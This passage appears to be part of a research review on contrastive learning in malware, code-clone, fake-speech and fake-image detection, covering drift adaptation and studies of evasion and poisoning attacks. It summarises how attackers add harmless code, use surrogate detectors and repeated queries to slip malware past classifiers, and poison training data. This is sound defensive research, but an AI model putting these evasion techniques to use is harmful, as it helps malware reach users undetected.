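The formula for the pseudo-loss suggests a similar weakness. If a malicious app lands among harmless ones and HCC labels it harmless, all its neighbours may have the same label as the wrong prediction, and the contrastive penalty can then be zero. The penalty can also be high for a correct prediction, because HCC averages over the neighbours with the other label, however few there are. With m at 1, if an app is correctly labelled malicious, a single harmless neighbour at distance 1.1 adds 0.9 to the penalty, even if the other 1,022 neighbours are malicious. Having 500 harmless neighbours at that distance would add the same amount. These are probable causes, but no experiment has isolated them.

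The pseudo-loss did better when HCC trained with family labels. With 200 labels a month, it placed 41.9% of the errors on APIGraph among the 200 most uncertain apps, compared with 38.7% for the predicted probability. On AndroZoo, the two were almost equal, at 60.0% and 60.5%. The pseudo-loss may therefore have ranked errors poorly on Hypercube partly because family labels were missing or because the apps were newer.

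A score that ranks a detector's errors poorly may still be useful for selecting training examples. Training on an app that the detector already classifies correctly can still improve it, while many misclassified apps may be near copies of one another. Chen and colleagues found that selecting apps by pseudo-loss raised F1 by about a point. Herzog and colleagues' Hypercube test does not contradict this result, because they only calculated pseudo-loss afterward and did not use it to select training apps.

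The pseudo-loss even worked better than predicted probability for choosing which predictions to withhold. Herzog and colleagues simulated a detector that withholds its most uncertain predictions, aiming for about 400 a month. Withholding by pseudo-loss raised HCC's F1 on the remaining apps from 39.1% to 43.2%, while withholding by predicted probability lowered it to 25.8%. F1 can fall when a detector withholds malware it has correctly caught, even if it also withholds some errors. But the pseudo-loss created more work for analysts, because it withheld 16.2% of apps, compared with 10.2% for predicted probability.

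### Testing the contrastive term directly

Haque and colleagues provide the ablation missing from the work on HCC. Their detector, CITADEL, learns from both labelled and unlabelled apps. It randomly flips about 1% of an app's features and predicts a label. If its confidence is at least 95%, CITADEL trains the network to predict the same label when about 5% of the features are flipped. It adds Khosla and colleagues' supervised contrastive loss for the labelled apps.

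CITADEL chooses apps for labelling by combining three signs of uncertainty: a small gap between the two class probabilities, a low top probability and a large distance from the nearest labelled app. The table shows F1 with 400 labels a month. LAMDA has about a million apps from 2013 to 2025. MaMaDroid is smaller, covers the same period and uses different features.

| Version of CITADEL | APIGraph | MaMaDroid | LAMDA |
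|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection, no contrastive loss | 79.9% | 27.8% | 36.1% |
| Combined selection, no contrastive loss | 93.0% | 44.6% | 77.0% |
| Combined selection, with contrastive loss | 93.5% | 44.9% | 77.7% |

The contrastive loss added 0.5 points on APIGraph, 0.3 on MaMaDroid and 0.7 on LAMDA. The gain on MaMaDroid is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Choosing apps well instead of at random added 13, 17 and 41 points, respectively. These results are the most direct evidence of the loss's own effect, but a contrastive loss might add more to a detector that doesn't already learn from unlabelled apps.

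CITADEL also beat HCC by a wide margin in some tests, but those comparisons are weaker evidence about the contrastive loss. On LAMDA, for example, CITADEL scored 77.7% and HCC 43.0%. HCC flagged about 90% of harmless apps as malware, which would make it useless. The ordinary SVM flagged 92%, so the failure was not specific to contrastive training.

Haque and colleagues' results on AndroZoo somewhat weaken the strongest evidence for HCC. They did not later retrain on apps from the months used to choose settings. With 400 labels a month, HCC scored 75.5%, about ten points less than in the two earlier studies. It still beat the SVM by almost five points, and by more than 11 with 50 labels a month. CITADEL scored 82.7% with 400 labels. It also took 96 seconds for one pass of initial training and one of retraining on 100,000 apps, compared with 2,312 seconds for HCC.

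### When most training apps have no labels

HCC needs labels to decide which kind of pair two apps form. If 20% of apps have labels, both apps are labelled in only about 4% of pairs. In *SEED*, Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues (2026) tested HCC with partly labelled training data and compared it with SEED, a detector that does not use a contrastive loss. One of them also worked on CITADEL, so the two studies are not fully independent.

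SEED matches each unlabelled app with a suitable labelled one and trains the network to represent the two in the same way. This pulls pairs of apps together, as contrastive learning does, but a modified cross-entropy loss keeps malicious and harmless apps apart. For new months without labels, SEED selects the apps least similar to those it was trained on, and analysts label them.

The scores below measure how well each detector caught malware without raising false alarms. They are averaged over the test months, and the maximum is 1. BODMAS is a dataset of Windows programs.

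| Dataset | HCC, all training labels | HCC, some training labels | SEED, some training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BODMAS | 0.795 | 0.613 | 0.810 |
| AndroZoo | 0.879 | 0.780 | 0.855 |

HCC's performance fell much more on BODMAS than on AndroZoo when it had only some of the labels. Amalapuram and colleagues suggest that BODMAS may lack the similarities between related malware that HCC's pairs rely on. SEED, also with only some of the labels, did slightly better than the fully labelled HCC on BODMAS and slightly worse on AndroZoo. On APIGraph, it was about level with the partly labelled HCC. SEED differs from HCC in several other ways, including how it stores old examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the contrastive loss, but it does show that a detector can adapt to drift without one.

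Researchers are still developing HCC's approach. HYDRA (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies hierarchical contrastive learning to graphs and aims to adapt to drift proactively. AURORA's comparison does not include HYDRA, so we don't yet know whether it would beat a well-tuned ordinary network on Hypercube.

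## Do contrastive malware detectors withstand malware altered to evade them?

Contrastive malware detectors are easy to evade unless they also train on altered malware. In the largest test on Android apps, one attack got 98.7% of malicious apps past HCC, the hierarchical contrastive classifier, and 96.5% past an ordinary network. Adversarial training made HCC much harder to evade, but other detectors gained more from it. The results that favour contrastive learning come from tests that did not adapt the malware to the detector, and from one study that added a contrastive loss to adversarial training.

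### What an attacker can change

Someone who alters malware to evade a detector has to keep the program working, whereas someone who alters a photograph to fool a classifier can change any pixel as long as the picture still looks the same. If a malicious app steals money by sending text messages, its author can't drop the permission to send them, even if that permission makes a detector more likely to flag the app. Attackers therefore mostly add things, such as harmless code from ordinary apps. In a list of ones and zeros that records which features an app has, an addition changes some zeros to ones but doesn't change any ones to zeros.

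A researcher can easily compute a change to a program's feature list that would fool a detector, but there may be no working program with the changed list. Some published attacks are unrealistic for this reason. More realistic tests use only changes an attacker could make to the program itself.

On the other hand, the changes can be large, because the user of an app never sees its code. Changes to images are kept within limits such as 8/255 so that the image still looks normal to a person. Suppose a linear detector adds up one weight per feature and flags any app with a score above 0. A malicious app scores 3, and each piece of harmless code added to it brings ten features with a weight of −0.05, which lowers the score by 0.5. Seven pieces bring the score to −0.5 and the app passes, although it still has all its suspicious features. A wide gap between malicious and harmless embeddings gives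 little protection if an attacker can keep adding code until the app crosses it.

Attackers rarely have access to the detector's internals, but they can train their own detector, called a surrogate, and test altered malware on it. They may also be able to submit apps to the real detector and see its verdicts.

### Seven detectors, one set of changes

McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tested HCC under these conditions in *REPLICANT* (2026). They used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train an attack on a surrogate to choose which code to add and when to submit the app. The attack can then submit each app to the real detector up to 20 times, and the detector returns only "malicious" or "harmless".

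The comparison is fairer than most. With one exception, all the attacks used the same collection of harmless code fragments, so a better result comes from a better selection of fragments rather than a larger supply. McFadden and colleagues attacked only malware that all seven detectors had caught, from the year after the detectors' training data. They used three feature sets, with 379 to 11,912 features, and repeated everything for two training years and ten random seeds. They calculated how the added fragments would change each app's features instead of rebuilding the app.

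The table shows attack success rates when the surrogate and target were the same type of detector and used the same features but were trained on different apps. APG is an earlier attack that picks whichever fragment seems to help most. The random attack randomly chooses which fragments to use and when to submit.

| Detector | REPLICANT | APG | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 99.1% | 99.1% | 74.2% |
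| SecSVM | 98.2% | 98.7% | 54.3% |
| Random forest | 93.3% | 65.8% | 70.7% |
| Ordinary network (DeepDrebin) | 96.5% | 94.5% | 57.9% |
| RAMDA | 99.9% | 64.5% | 82.6% |
| HCC | 98.7% | 96.1% | 81.6% |
| DRMD | 90.2% | 25.2% | 16.8% |

None of the detectors withstood REPLICANT, so HCC's two-point disadvantage against the ordinary network hardly matters. The random attack evaded HCC 81.6% of the time but the ordinary network only 57.9% of the time. This suggests that adding harmless code moves malware across HCC's decision boundary more easily than across the ordinary network's. DRMD, a detector trained by reinforcement learning, stopped most of the random attacks.

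As with image classifiers, a malware detector's resistance to random changes poorly predicts its resistance to changes chosen to evade it. SecSVM is a linear SVM that caps every weight so that no single feature can determine the classification. The cap cut the random attack's success rate by 20 points but REPLICANT's by less than one. REPLICANT also evaded DRMD nine times out of ten, although DRMD looks strong against both APG and random changes.

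HCC's weakness to random changes also depends on how researchers label the apps. In the main test, an app counted as malware if at least two antivirus programs flagged it. When McFadden and colleagues required four, random changes succeeded 92.0% of the time against HCC and 88.3% against the ordinary network, a gap of only 3.7 points. Under that stricter rule, REPLICANT evaded HCC, the ordinary network and DRMD at least 99.9% of the time.

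An attacker does best when the surrogate matches the target. Across all combinations of surrogate and target, including different detectors, features and training years, REPLICANT's average success rate was 78.8%. Apps altered to fool the surrogate and then left unchanged evaded the target only 43.3% of the time. Much of the danger therefore comes from attackers who can keep submitting apps to the target and learn from its verdicts.

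### Is the contrastive loss to blame?

The REPLICANT results show that HCC's contrastive loss did not protect it, but not that the loss made it weaker. HCC has a four-layer encoder followed by a three-layer classifier, while DeepDrebin has two hidden layers of 200 units each. They also differ in training length and use of dropout. To isolate the effect of the contrastive loss, McFadden and colleagues would have needed to compare HCC with the same network trained without that loss, which they did not do.

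The contrastive loss could plausibly do harm. HCC's training draws harmless apps together, so a malicious app with enough harmless code may land among them. Even without an attack, many of the samples CADE got wrong lay at ordinary distances from a known group. But a larger network trained with cross-entropy might behave the same way.

The result is evidence against a simple version of the geometric argument. The margin in HCC's loss does not limit how far added code can move an app's embedding.

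### Training on altered malware

McFadden and colleagues then applied adversarial training to all seven detectors, using only the Drebin features. In each of 15 rounds, they attacked the detector, added the altered apps that evaded it to its training data, and retrained it. They did this once with REPLICANT and once with APG. In the final tests, both attacks had full access to the detector, including its confidence scores.

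| Detector | Trained on REPLICANT, attacked by REPLICANT | Trained on REPLICANT, attacked by APG | Trained on APG, attacked by REPLICANT | Trained on APG, attacked by APG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCC | 18.2% | 51.2% | 25.7% | 46.6% |
| Ordinary network | 7.2% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 13.6% |
| Random forest | 1.9% | 3.7% | 77.4% | 7.8% |
| DRMD | 7.6% | 8.8% | 86.4% | 12.2% |
| Average of all seven | 9.9% | 16.3% | 62.4% | 35.6% |

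After training on REPLICANT, HCC was the easiest of the seven detectors to evade under either attack. An attacker would use whichever attack works better against a given detector, and that attack succeeded 51.2% of the time against HCC, compared with 17.2% against the ordinary network. Training HCC on APG instead lowered its rate only to 46.6%.

HCC did comparatively well against REPLICANT after training on APG, when only the ordinary network was harder to evade. DRMD and the random forest remained very easy to evade. McFadden and colleagues attribute the general weakness of APG training to the way APG keeps choosing the same few fragments, so that the detector is never trained on most combinations of the others. REPLICANT tries many combinations while it learns, and the detector trains on all of the altered apps this produces.

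Adversarial training lowered HCC's F1 on unaltered apps only slightly in the first month of testing, from 82.3% to 81.7%, while DRMD's fell from 76.8% to 65.9%. Over three years without updates, however, training on REPLICANT lowered HCC's average F1 from 28.6% to 26.3% and raised the ordinary network's from 24.7% to 29.0%.

More importantly, the training protects only against familiar changes. McFadden and colleagues repeated it with half of the code fragments. REPLICANT's average success rate was 8.7% when the attacker was restricted to the same half, but 91.3% when the attacker could use all the fragments. The detectors seem to have learned to discount particular additions rather than harmless code in general. A defender can't list every piece of harmless code that an attacker might find, so the low success rates in the table come from a case that favours the defender.

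### Updating a hardened detector

A malware detector also needs regular updates to keep up with concept drift, and these updates can undo adversarial training. McFadden and colleagues followed the detectors for three years, in some cases updating them every month with 400 newly labelled apps. The table gives averages over the seven detectors against an attack that was trained with full access to them.

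| Training and updates | F1 on unaltered apps | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no updates | 26.7% | 99.9% |
| Ordinary training, monthly updates | 49.8% | 98.2% |
| Adversarial training, no updates | 29.5% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training, monthly updates | 47.9% | 19.4% |
| Adversarial training, updates that include altered malware | 49.0% | 0.6% |

The usual updates contain no altered malware, so when they move the detector's boundary to fit the new apps, nothing in the loss keeps altered malware on the malicious side. Fine-tuning an adversarially trained image encoder on clean images carries the same risk. The remedy in the last row alters each month's new malware to evade the detector and adds the altered versions to the update. This preserved nearly all of the protection and most of the accuracy.

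The attack success rates in this table are lower than a real deployment should expect, because the attack was trained only once, before the detectors changed. When it could train against the hardened detectors, its success rate was 9.9% instead of 0.1%. An attacker who retrained every month would presumably do better than 0.6% against the detectors in the last row.

### Can a drift detector catch altered malware?

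CADE uses contrastive embeddings to find apps unlike any known group, which analysts then inspect. It might catch altered malware that a classifier misses, because alterations can make a program unusual. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), who did not create CADE, tested this for CADE and Transcendent, another drift detector, in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*.

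Each drift detector worked alongside an ordinary neural network that classified the programs. To succeed, an altered program had to get past the classifier and stay out of the 500 programs that the drift detector ranked as most unusual. The attacker knew a random 10% of the training data, used it to build surrogate models, and looked for a single change that would work on all malware.

The classifier alone was easy to fool. On the Windows programs in BODMAS, the attacker could alter only 17 of the 2,381 features. Changing them by up to a quarter of their range fooled the classifier 77.7% of the time, and changing them by up to three quarters fooled it every time.

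Against CADE, altering malware beyond a certain point could lower the attack's overall success rate, because the encoder placed the altered malware far from every known group. Suppose the harmless training apps are typically at a distance of 2 from their centre, and this distance typically varies by 0.5. Altered malware at a distance of 2.2 gets a score of 0.4 and looks ordinary. A larger change might put it at a distance of 5, giving it a score of 6 and sending it to an analyst, even though the classifier is more confident that it is harmless.

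This hinders attackers, but they can respond by making smaller changes. They can also aim for the centre of the harmless group instead of just trying to fool the classifier. When Yang and colleagues did this with a surrogate contrastive encoder, the attack's success fell more slowly as the change grew.

CADE's resistance depended on how it used the embeddings as well as on the contrastive encoder that produced them. Transcendent was built on the same kind of encoder, but it measures how far a program lies from a decision boundary, so malware that lands far out on the harmless side can look like a typical harmless program. Against Transcendent, but not CADE, attackers who made large changes to malware could do better by only trying to fool the classifier than by aiming for the centre of the harmless group.

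Yang and colleagues also tested poisoning, in which the attacker adds programs to the training data. These programs were harmless and correctly labelled, but they contained the change that the attacker would later make to malware, so that the detector would learn to associate the change with harmless software. Adding more of them sometimes made the attack on CADE less successful. This effect comes from CADE's reconstruction loss, not its contrastive loss. The encoder has to keep enough detail to reconstruct every program, and there was too little room near the centre of the harmless programs to keep so many similar ones distinct, so the encoder moved them outwards.

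Yang and colleagues adapted these attacks to the drift detectors, which makes them more informative than a test with fixed changes. But they altered feature lists instead of programs, and for Android they assumed that an attacker could add any feature, so the exact success rates may not hold for working apps.

### Obfuscated malware and unfamiliar datasets

Contrastive learning did much better on malware whose obfuscation was not tailored to the detector. Obfuscation changes a program's code but not what it does, for instance by reordering sections or adding useless instructions. In *Malfustection* (2021), Maghouli, Fereydooni and colleagues turned each program into a greyscale image, with one pixel per byte, and reasoned that image augmentations could stand in for obfuscation. For example, flipping an image would resemble reordering code, and blurring it would resemble adding or removing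 a few lines.

The networks were trained on eight classes of malware and on harmless Windows system files. The test set contained 1,228 obfuscated malicious programs, a class absent from training, and 1,199 other system files.

| Training | Accuracy on obfuscated malware and harmless files |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101, no augmentation | 69.2% |
| ResNet-101, with augmentation | 89.2% |
| SimCLR, then fine-tuning with labels | 96.2% |

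Augmentation accounts for 20 points of the improvement and SimCLR for another seven. Some of those seven points may not come from the contrastive loss, because Maghouli and colleagues credit SimCLR's result partly to a larger number of augmentations, and the training lengths also differed. Still, SimCLR missed only 41 of the malicious programs and wrongly flagged 51 harmless files.

The result supports the invariance argument, since the augmentations were meant to resemble the changes in the test. But the test measured robustness to distribution shift, because nobody altered the obfuscated programs in response to SimCLR's outputs. REPLICANT's results suggest that an attacker who could alter and resubmit programs would evade detection far more often, though the two studies used different detectors and different kinds of software.

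Rudd, Krisiloff and colleagues also tested contrastive embeddings on data from a new source in *Efficient Malware Analysis Using Metric Embeddings* (2022). They used the tool CAPA to identify what each program can do, such as read files or connect to a network, and grouped programs with similar abilities. For two programs whose embeddings are a distance D apart, the loss is D if they belong to the same group and max(0, 10 − D) if they don't. The encoder reduces 2,381 features to 32 numbers.

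Rudd and colleagues trained the encoder on EMBER, a set of Windows programs, and then fitted classifiers to its embeddings of programs from a larger collection called SOREL-20M. They measured the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious program higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. This probability was 0.973 with the contrastive embeddings and 0.981 with all the original features. When they added a loss that ranks programs by how similar their abilities are, the figure for the contrastive embeddings rose to 0.976.

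The embeddings kept most of the useful information on a new dataset, but they gave no advantage in accuracy over the original features. Rudd and colleagues announce an analysis of adversarial robustness in their introduction, but their workshop paper gives no results from one. The embeddings' shorter length does not in itself make them harder to manipulate, because the encoder computes them from the same features that an attacker can change.

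### Adding a contrastive loss to adversarial training

The best evidence that a contrastive loss can help against deliberate changes comes from *RoMA* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Its classifier reads the raw bytes of a program already known to be malicious and predicts which of 18 hacking groups made it, rather than detecting malware. Groups often try to hide their involvement, so they have a reason to alter their programs.

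RoMA trains on each program together with a copy altered only in parts of the file that the program does not need in order to run. To make the alterations stronger, RoMA learns a set of shared patterns, called global perturbations, which it applies to many programs and keeps refining. Its training objective combines cross-entropy on the original and altered programs, a contrastive loss, and a penalty for giving the two versions different predictions. The contrastive loss treats programs from the same group as positive pairs, whether or not they have been altered, so it directly penalizes changes in a program's embedding when an attacker alters the file.

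RoMA was 80.1% accurate against a 50-step PGD attack with full access to the network, compared with 36.9% for the next best method, adversarial training with four-step PGD, and 1.7% for an ordinary network. RoMA was also the most accurate on unaltered programs, at 91.0%. Sun and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed.

| Version of RoMA | Unaltered programs | PGD, 50 steps |
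|---|---|---|
| Complete | 91.0% | 80.1% |
| Without the contrastive loss | 84.4% | 55.7% |
| Without the contrastive loss and the prediction penalty | 83.6% | 51.1% |
| Without global perturbations | 90.7% | 14.2% |
| Without all three | 87.9% | 10.3% |

The contrastive loss added 24 points under attack, a much larger effect than in most of the image experiments. But the gain depended on training with strong attacks. The contrastive loss and the prediction penalty together added 29 points when training included global perturbations, but only about four when it didn't. Training a detector to represent altered and original programs similarly seems to help only when the altered ones resemble what a serious attacker would produce.

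The attacker in this test had full knowledge of the network, and running the attack for 70 steps instead of 50 lowered RoMA's accuracy only slightly, to 78.8%. However, RoMA trains on changes to four kinds of places in a file, and Sun and colleagues do not report what happens when an attacker changes other places. McFadden and colleagues' experiment with half of the code fragments shows how much that can matter. Sun and colleagues also don't test programs from a later period, so we can't tell from their result how well this protection combines with updates for drift.

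### Protection against one attack may not cover another

A detector can resist one attack well but have no defence against another. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) showed this in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* for AdvDA, a Windows detector that adapts to drift without a contrastive loss. AdvDA turns programs into images and trains its encoder to make old and new malware hard to tell apart. The researchers updated it every month with 500 labelled programs and tested it on the next month's malware.

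Two very different attacks were tested on the detector AdvDA. PGD had full access to the detector and slightly changed every pixel of a program's image, but the altered image might not correspond to any working program. MalGuise used only the detector's score and altered the program itself while preserving its behaviour. PGD evaded AdvDA every time, and MalGuise evaded it 13% of the time. MalGuise succeeded more than 90% of the time against MalConv, a detector that reads raw bytes, so its low success rate against AdvDA does not mean it is a weak attack. Li and colleagues suggest that AdvDA's image network is insensitive to small, scattered changes.

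Training detectors on an attack worked well against that same attack, cutting PGD's success rate to as little as 3.2% and MalGuise's to 5.1%. But detectors trained on MalGuise's programs still failed against PGD every time, and those trained on PGD were generally no harder for MalGuise to evade than the original. PGD spreads tiny changes over the whole image, while MalGuise makes larger changes in a few places, so training a detector to ignore one kind of change does little to prepare it for the other.

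Training could fail even against a larger version of the same attack. At a 2% false alarm rate, the best version trained on PGD at 2/255 missed 70% of malware altered at 8/255, compared with 9% for the version trained at 8/255. AdvDA is not contrastive, so these figures don't show how well HCC or RoMA would do. But they give a reason to doubt that a contrastive detector trained against one attack will resist others. After training on REPLICANT, HCC itself did much worse against APG than against REPLICANT.

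## Does contrastive learning help detect altered code, audio and AI-generated images?

Contrastive learning helps most when the test alterations are of the same kinds used to make the training pairs. In the experiments on code and speech, it gave large gains against those alterations and smaller or uneven gains against some others. Detectors of AI-generated images that use CLIP's features can recognise images from generators they weren't trained on, but attacks optimised against them or similar detectors make them perform worse than chance.

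### Rewritten code as a positive pair

Clone detection means finding programs that do the same thing, even when their code is different. *Contrastive Code Representation Learning* (Jain, Jain and colleagues, 2020) introduced ContraCode, which trains an encoder for this by rewriting programs automatically. Ten of its 11 types of rewrite leave a program's behaviour unchanged. These include renaming variables, deleting code that has no effect, and replacing (2 + 3) * 4 with 20. The eleventh drops about a tenth of a function's lines, which can change what the function does.

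ContraCode applies a random selection of these rewrites to 1.8 million JavaScript functions from GitHub. Two versions of the same function form a positive pair, and versions of other functions are the negatives. A queue like MoCo's holds more than 100,000 negatives. The versions in a positive pair differ in about 65% of their tokens (the words and symbols that make up code), so the encoder can't rely on matching text.

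Jain and colleagues collected 274 programs that people had written to solve 33 programming problems. To test the encoder, they used only the cosine similarity of its embeddings to predict whether two programs solved the same problem. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen matching pair gets a higher similarity than a randomly chosen non-matching pair. Random guessing would score 0.5.

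They then made the test adversarial by rewriting one program in each pair several ways and keeping the version that caused the largest error.

| Model | Ordinary code | Worst of 4 versions | Worst of 16 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the text directly | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Untrained network | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| RoBERTa | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| ContraCode | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| ContraCode and RoBERTa losses together | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

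RoBERTa learns by filling in hidden tokens, which rewards attention to exact wording. ContraCode is barely better than RoBERTa on ordinary code but far better on rewritten code, though its score of 0.58 on the worst of 16 versions is still close to chance.

Testing a model on the worst of several versions makes it fail more often. Suppose a random rewrite fools a model 20% of the time. If the attempts are independent, at least one of four rewrites will fool it 59% of the time, and at least one of 16 will fool it 97% of the time. If a random rewrite fools the model only 2% of the time, those rates fall to 8% and 28%. An attacker who tried hundreds of versions would presumably fool ContraCode more often than this test did.

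The test also favoured ContraCode because the same generator produced the test edits and the model's training pairs, so only the programs were new to it. The result therefore shows that a contrastive encoder can learn to ignore a known list of rewrites, and that this protects it even when an attacker picks the most damaging one.

Adding RoBERTa's loss to ContraCode's gave the best score on ordinary code but cut the score on the worst of 16 versions from 0.58 to 0.10. Jain and colleagues suggest that filling in missing tokens teaches the network fragile features. They also averaged the token embeddings for the combined model but took the maximum for the others, which may have contributed to the drop.

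It is less clear how much of ContraCode's robustness comes from the contrastive loss rather than the rewrites. When Jain and colleagues used rewrites as plain augmentation in supervised training, accuracy at inferring the types of variables fell from 45.7% to 44.1%. Contrastive pre-training raised it to 46.9%. But they used only two of the 11 rewrites for the augmentation and tested the resulting network only on ordinary code, so this comparison can't show how well augmentation alone would protect a network against edited code.

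### Rewrites missing from the list

Later work applied the same idea to larger code models. *ContraBERT* (2023) found that the widely used models CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT were weak against adversarial examples, and used contrastive learning on program variants to make them more robust. In *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested all of these models, including the two versions of ContraBERT, on rewritten programs and found that they still lost a lot of accuracy.

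Their own method, InvPT, continues training an existing model on code rewritten in six ways, such as by turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop or swapping the branches of an "if" statement. It uses the supervised contrastive loss of Khosla and colleagues, but groups examples by original function instead of class label, so all versions of one function count as positives.

InvPT improved every model on every rewritten test set, with a median gain of 8.1 points in clone detection and 3.6 in classifying programs by the problem they solve. The researchers trained only on Java and Python, but the gains carried over to C and C++. InvPT did not recover most of the accuracy lost to rewriting. He and colleagues note that the test programs combine the same six rewrites used in training, so they claim robustness only to that family of rewrites.

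Even a short list of rewrites is hard to get right. InvPT changes `x += 1` to `x = x + 1`, which is harmless for ordinary numbers. But if `x` is a list in Python, the first form can modify that list while the second creates a new one, so any other part of the program that uses the old list will behave differently. He and colleagues accept this risk because their test programs mostly do arithmetic.

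A test with only six rewrites could miss weaknesses that a longer list reveals. In *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested 14 clone detectors with 51 rewrites on three datasets. Excluding detectors that prompt a language model, 25 combinations of detector and dataset had an F1 above 90% on the original programs. Applying all the rewrites together lowered F1 by at least 10 points in 21 of these 25. Only some of the detectors were contrastive, so this is evidence about how demanding the rewrites are, not about the effect of the contrastive loss.

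The same type of rewrite can also be done in different ways. Turning an "if" statement into a "switch", for instance, can mean writing the shared code once or copying it into each case. Xu and colleagues compared such alternatives at the same places and with the same number of edits, and found that the alternatives sometimes caused similar overall losses but errors on different pairs of programs. A classifier trained on one version may therefore still be vulnerable to the other.

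Xu and colleagues also separate two kinds of failure. In the first, the detector can no longer tell clones from other pairs. In the second, it still ranks clones higher, but all the scores have moved, so the old threshold gives wrong answers. Moving the threshold can repair only the second. These rewrites were chosen in advance, so an attacker who searched among them for each program could do more harm.

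### Fake speech made quieter or noisier

Simple changes to a recording can also get AI-generated speech past a detector. *CLAD* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied seven manipulations that require no knowledge of the detector: added noise, volume changes, fading, time stretching, resampling, time shifting and echoes.

The fake-speech detector CLAD treats two manipulated copies of one recording as a positive pair and other recordings as negatives. Contrastive training compares only the directions of embeddings, so CLAD adds a "length loss" that pulls the embeddings of real speech towards zero and pushes those of fake speech out to a length of at least 4. The reasoning is that real recordings resemble one another more than fakes from different speech generators do. A linear classifier then labels each recording as real or fake.

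The table shows the share of fakes that each detector accepted as real. CLAD uses the same network design as AASIST, an earlier detector. The two rows between them show the effects of augmentation and the contrastive loss with that design.

| Detector | Unaltered | Volume cut to a tenth | White noise | Curved fade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | 4.6% | 36.6% | 18.0% | 30.4% |
| Res-TSSDNet | 1.6% | 10.1% | 51.3% | 11.6% |
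| AASIST | 0.8% | 9.1% | 0.1% | 31.2% |
| AASIST, trained on the manipulations | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 11.5% |
| Contrastive loss without length loss | 4.4% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| CLAD | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

In every setting Wu and colleagues tried, CLAD accepted at most 1.63% of fakes. It also worked when two manipulations were combined. Lowering the volume and adding white noise got 86% of fakes past RawNet2, but almost none past CLAD.

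Training AASIST on the manipulations without a contrastive loss fixed its problem with volume, and it had no problem with white noise to begin with. The contrastive loss made a clear difference on fading. This augmentation cut the share of accepted fakes from 31.2% to 11.5%, and using the contrastive loss instead of ordinary training cut it to 2.0%. On unaltered and noisy recordings, though, the contrastive loss alone did worse than augmentation. CLAD needed the length loss, which relies on labels, to do well on everything.

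Wu and colleagues manipulated only the fakes, so a detector could also do well by rejecting any audio that shows signs of manipulation. They think AASIST does this with noise, since it accepted fewer noisy fakes than clean ones. CLAD may do the same with volume. If volume had no effect on CLAD, it would accept the same 1.1% of fakes at any volume, but it accepted only 0.06% of the quiet ones. It might therefore reject more real speech when the speaker is quiet, but the experiment did not measure this.

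### Manipulations left out of CLAD's training

Wu and colleagues trained eight more versions of CLAD, each without one type of manipulation, and tested each version on the type left out of its training. They counted white noise and background noise as separate types.

| Missing manipulation | AASIST | CLAD without it | Full CLAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved fade | 31.2% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Volume cut to a tenth | 9.1% | 7.4% | 0.1% |
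| Resampling | 1.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| White noise | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Time stretching | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CLAD kept most of its advantage under fading, perhaps because a fade is a gradual change in volume and its training still included volume changes. It lost most of its advantage under volume changes. The low figures for the remaining manipulations are weak evidence of robustness to unfamiliar manipulations, because they barely affected AASIST either. Mintun and colleagues found a similar pattern for images, where an augmentation helped mainly against corruptions that resembled it.

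All these results also come from one dataset, ASVspoof 2019. Wu and colleagues left out the 2021 versions because the existing detectors already did badly on them without any manipulation. *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) criticises most work on these detectors for covering few kinds of change or not testing across datasets.

The same everyday changes are more effective when an attacker chooses them to suit the detector. In *Proteus*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed (2026) built a tool that searches for sequences of changes, such as compression, noise, reverberation and simulated internet calls, that fool the commercial detector made by their company, Resemble AI. It first tries combinations systematically, then uses reinforcement learning to find longer sequences. Some sequences reliably reversed the detector's classification while leaving the words and the speaker's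 identity recognisable. The company retrains the detector on these sequences, which adds newly discovered attacks to its training data but can't show that no others remain.

Wu and colleagues did not test CLAD against a search like this, or against an attack that uses gradients to compute the most damaging sound. They set such attacks aside as resource-intensive and often dependent on knowledge of the detector. That is a fair reason to study simple manipulations first, but it means that CLAD's 1.63% error rate does not measure how well it withstands a capable attacker.

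New ways of generating speech can also make the list out of date. According to *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), researchers have tested robustness almost entirely with changes made after the speech was generated. Some speech generators now include neural codecs, which compress speech and reconstruct it with a neural network, so codec traces can be present from the start.

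### Recognising images from unseen generators

A detector of AI-generated images can't be trained on generators that don't exist yet. In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) tested an ordinary detector on generators it hadn't seen. The detector was a ResNet-50 trained on 720,000 images, half of them real and half from ProGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). It recognised many images from other GANs. But it caught only 3% of images from a latent diffusion model, a newer kind of generator that produces a picture by removing noise in steps, while labelling over 99% of real images correctly.

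Ojha and colleagues explain that the network had learned to detect traces specific to GANs and classified everything else as real. They froze CLIP's image encoder so that it would not be trained on fakes. They then computed embeddings for the same ProGAN and real images, and classified new images using either a linear probe or the nearest labelled embedding.

| Detector | Average accuracy, 19 test sets | Latent diffusion images |
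|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, fully trained | 64.7% | 51.3% |
| CLIP's encoder, fully trained | 60.6% | 50.7% |
| CLIP's encoder, frozen, linear probe | 81.4% | 94.2% |
| CLIP's encoder, frozen, nearest neighbours | 84.3% | 91.3% |

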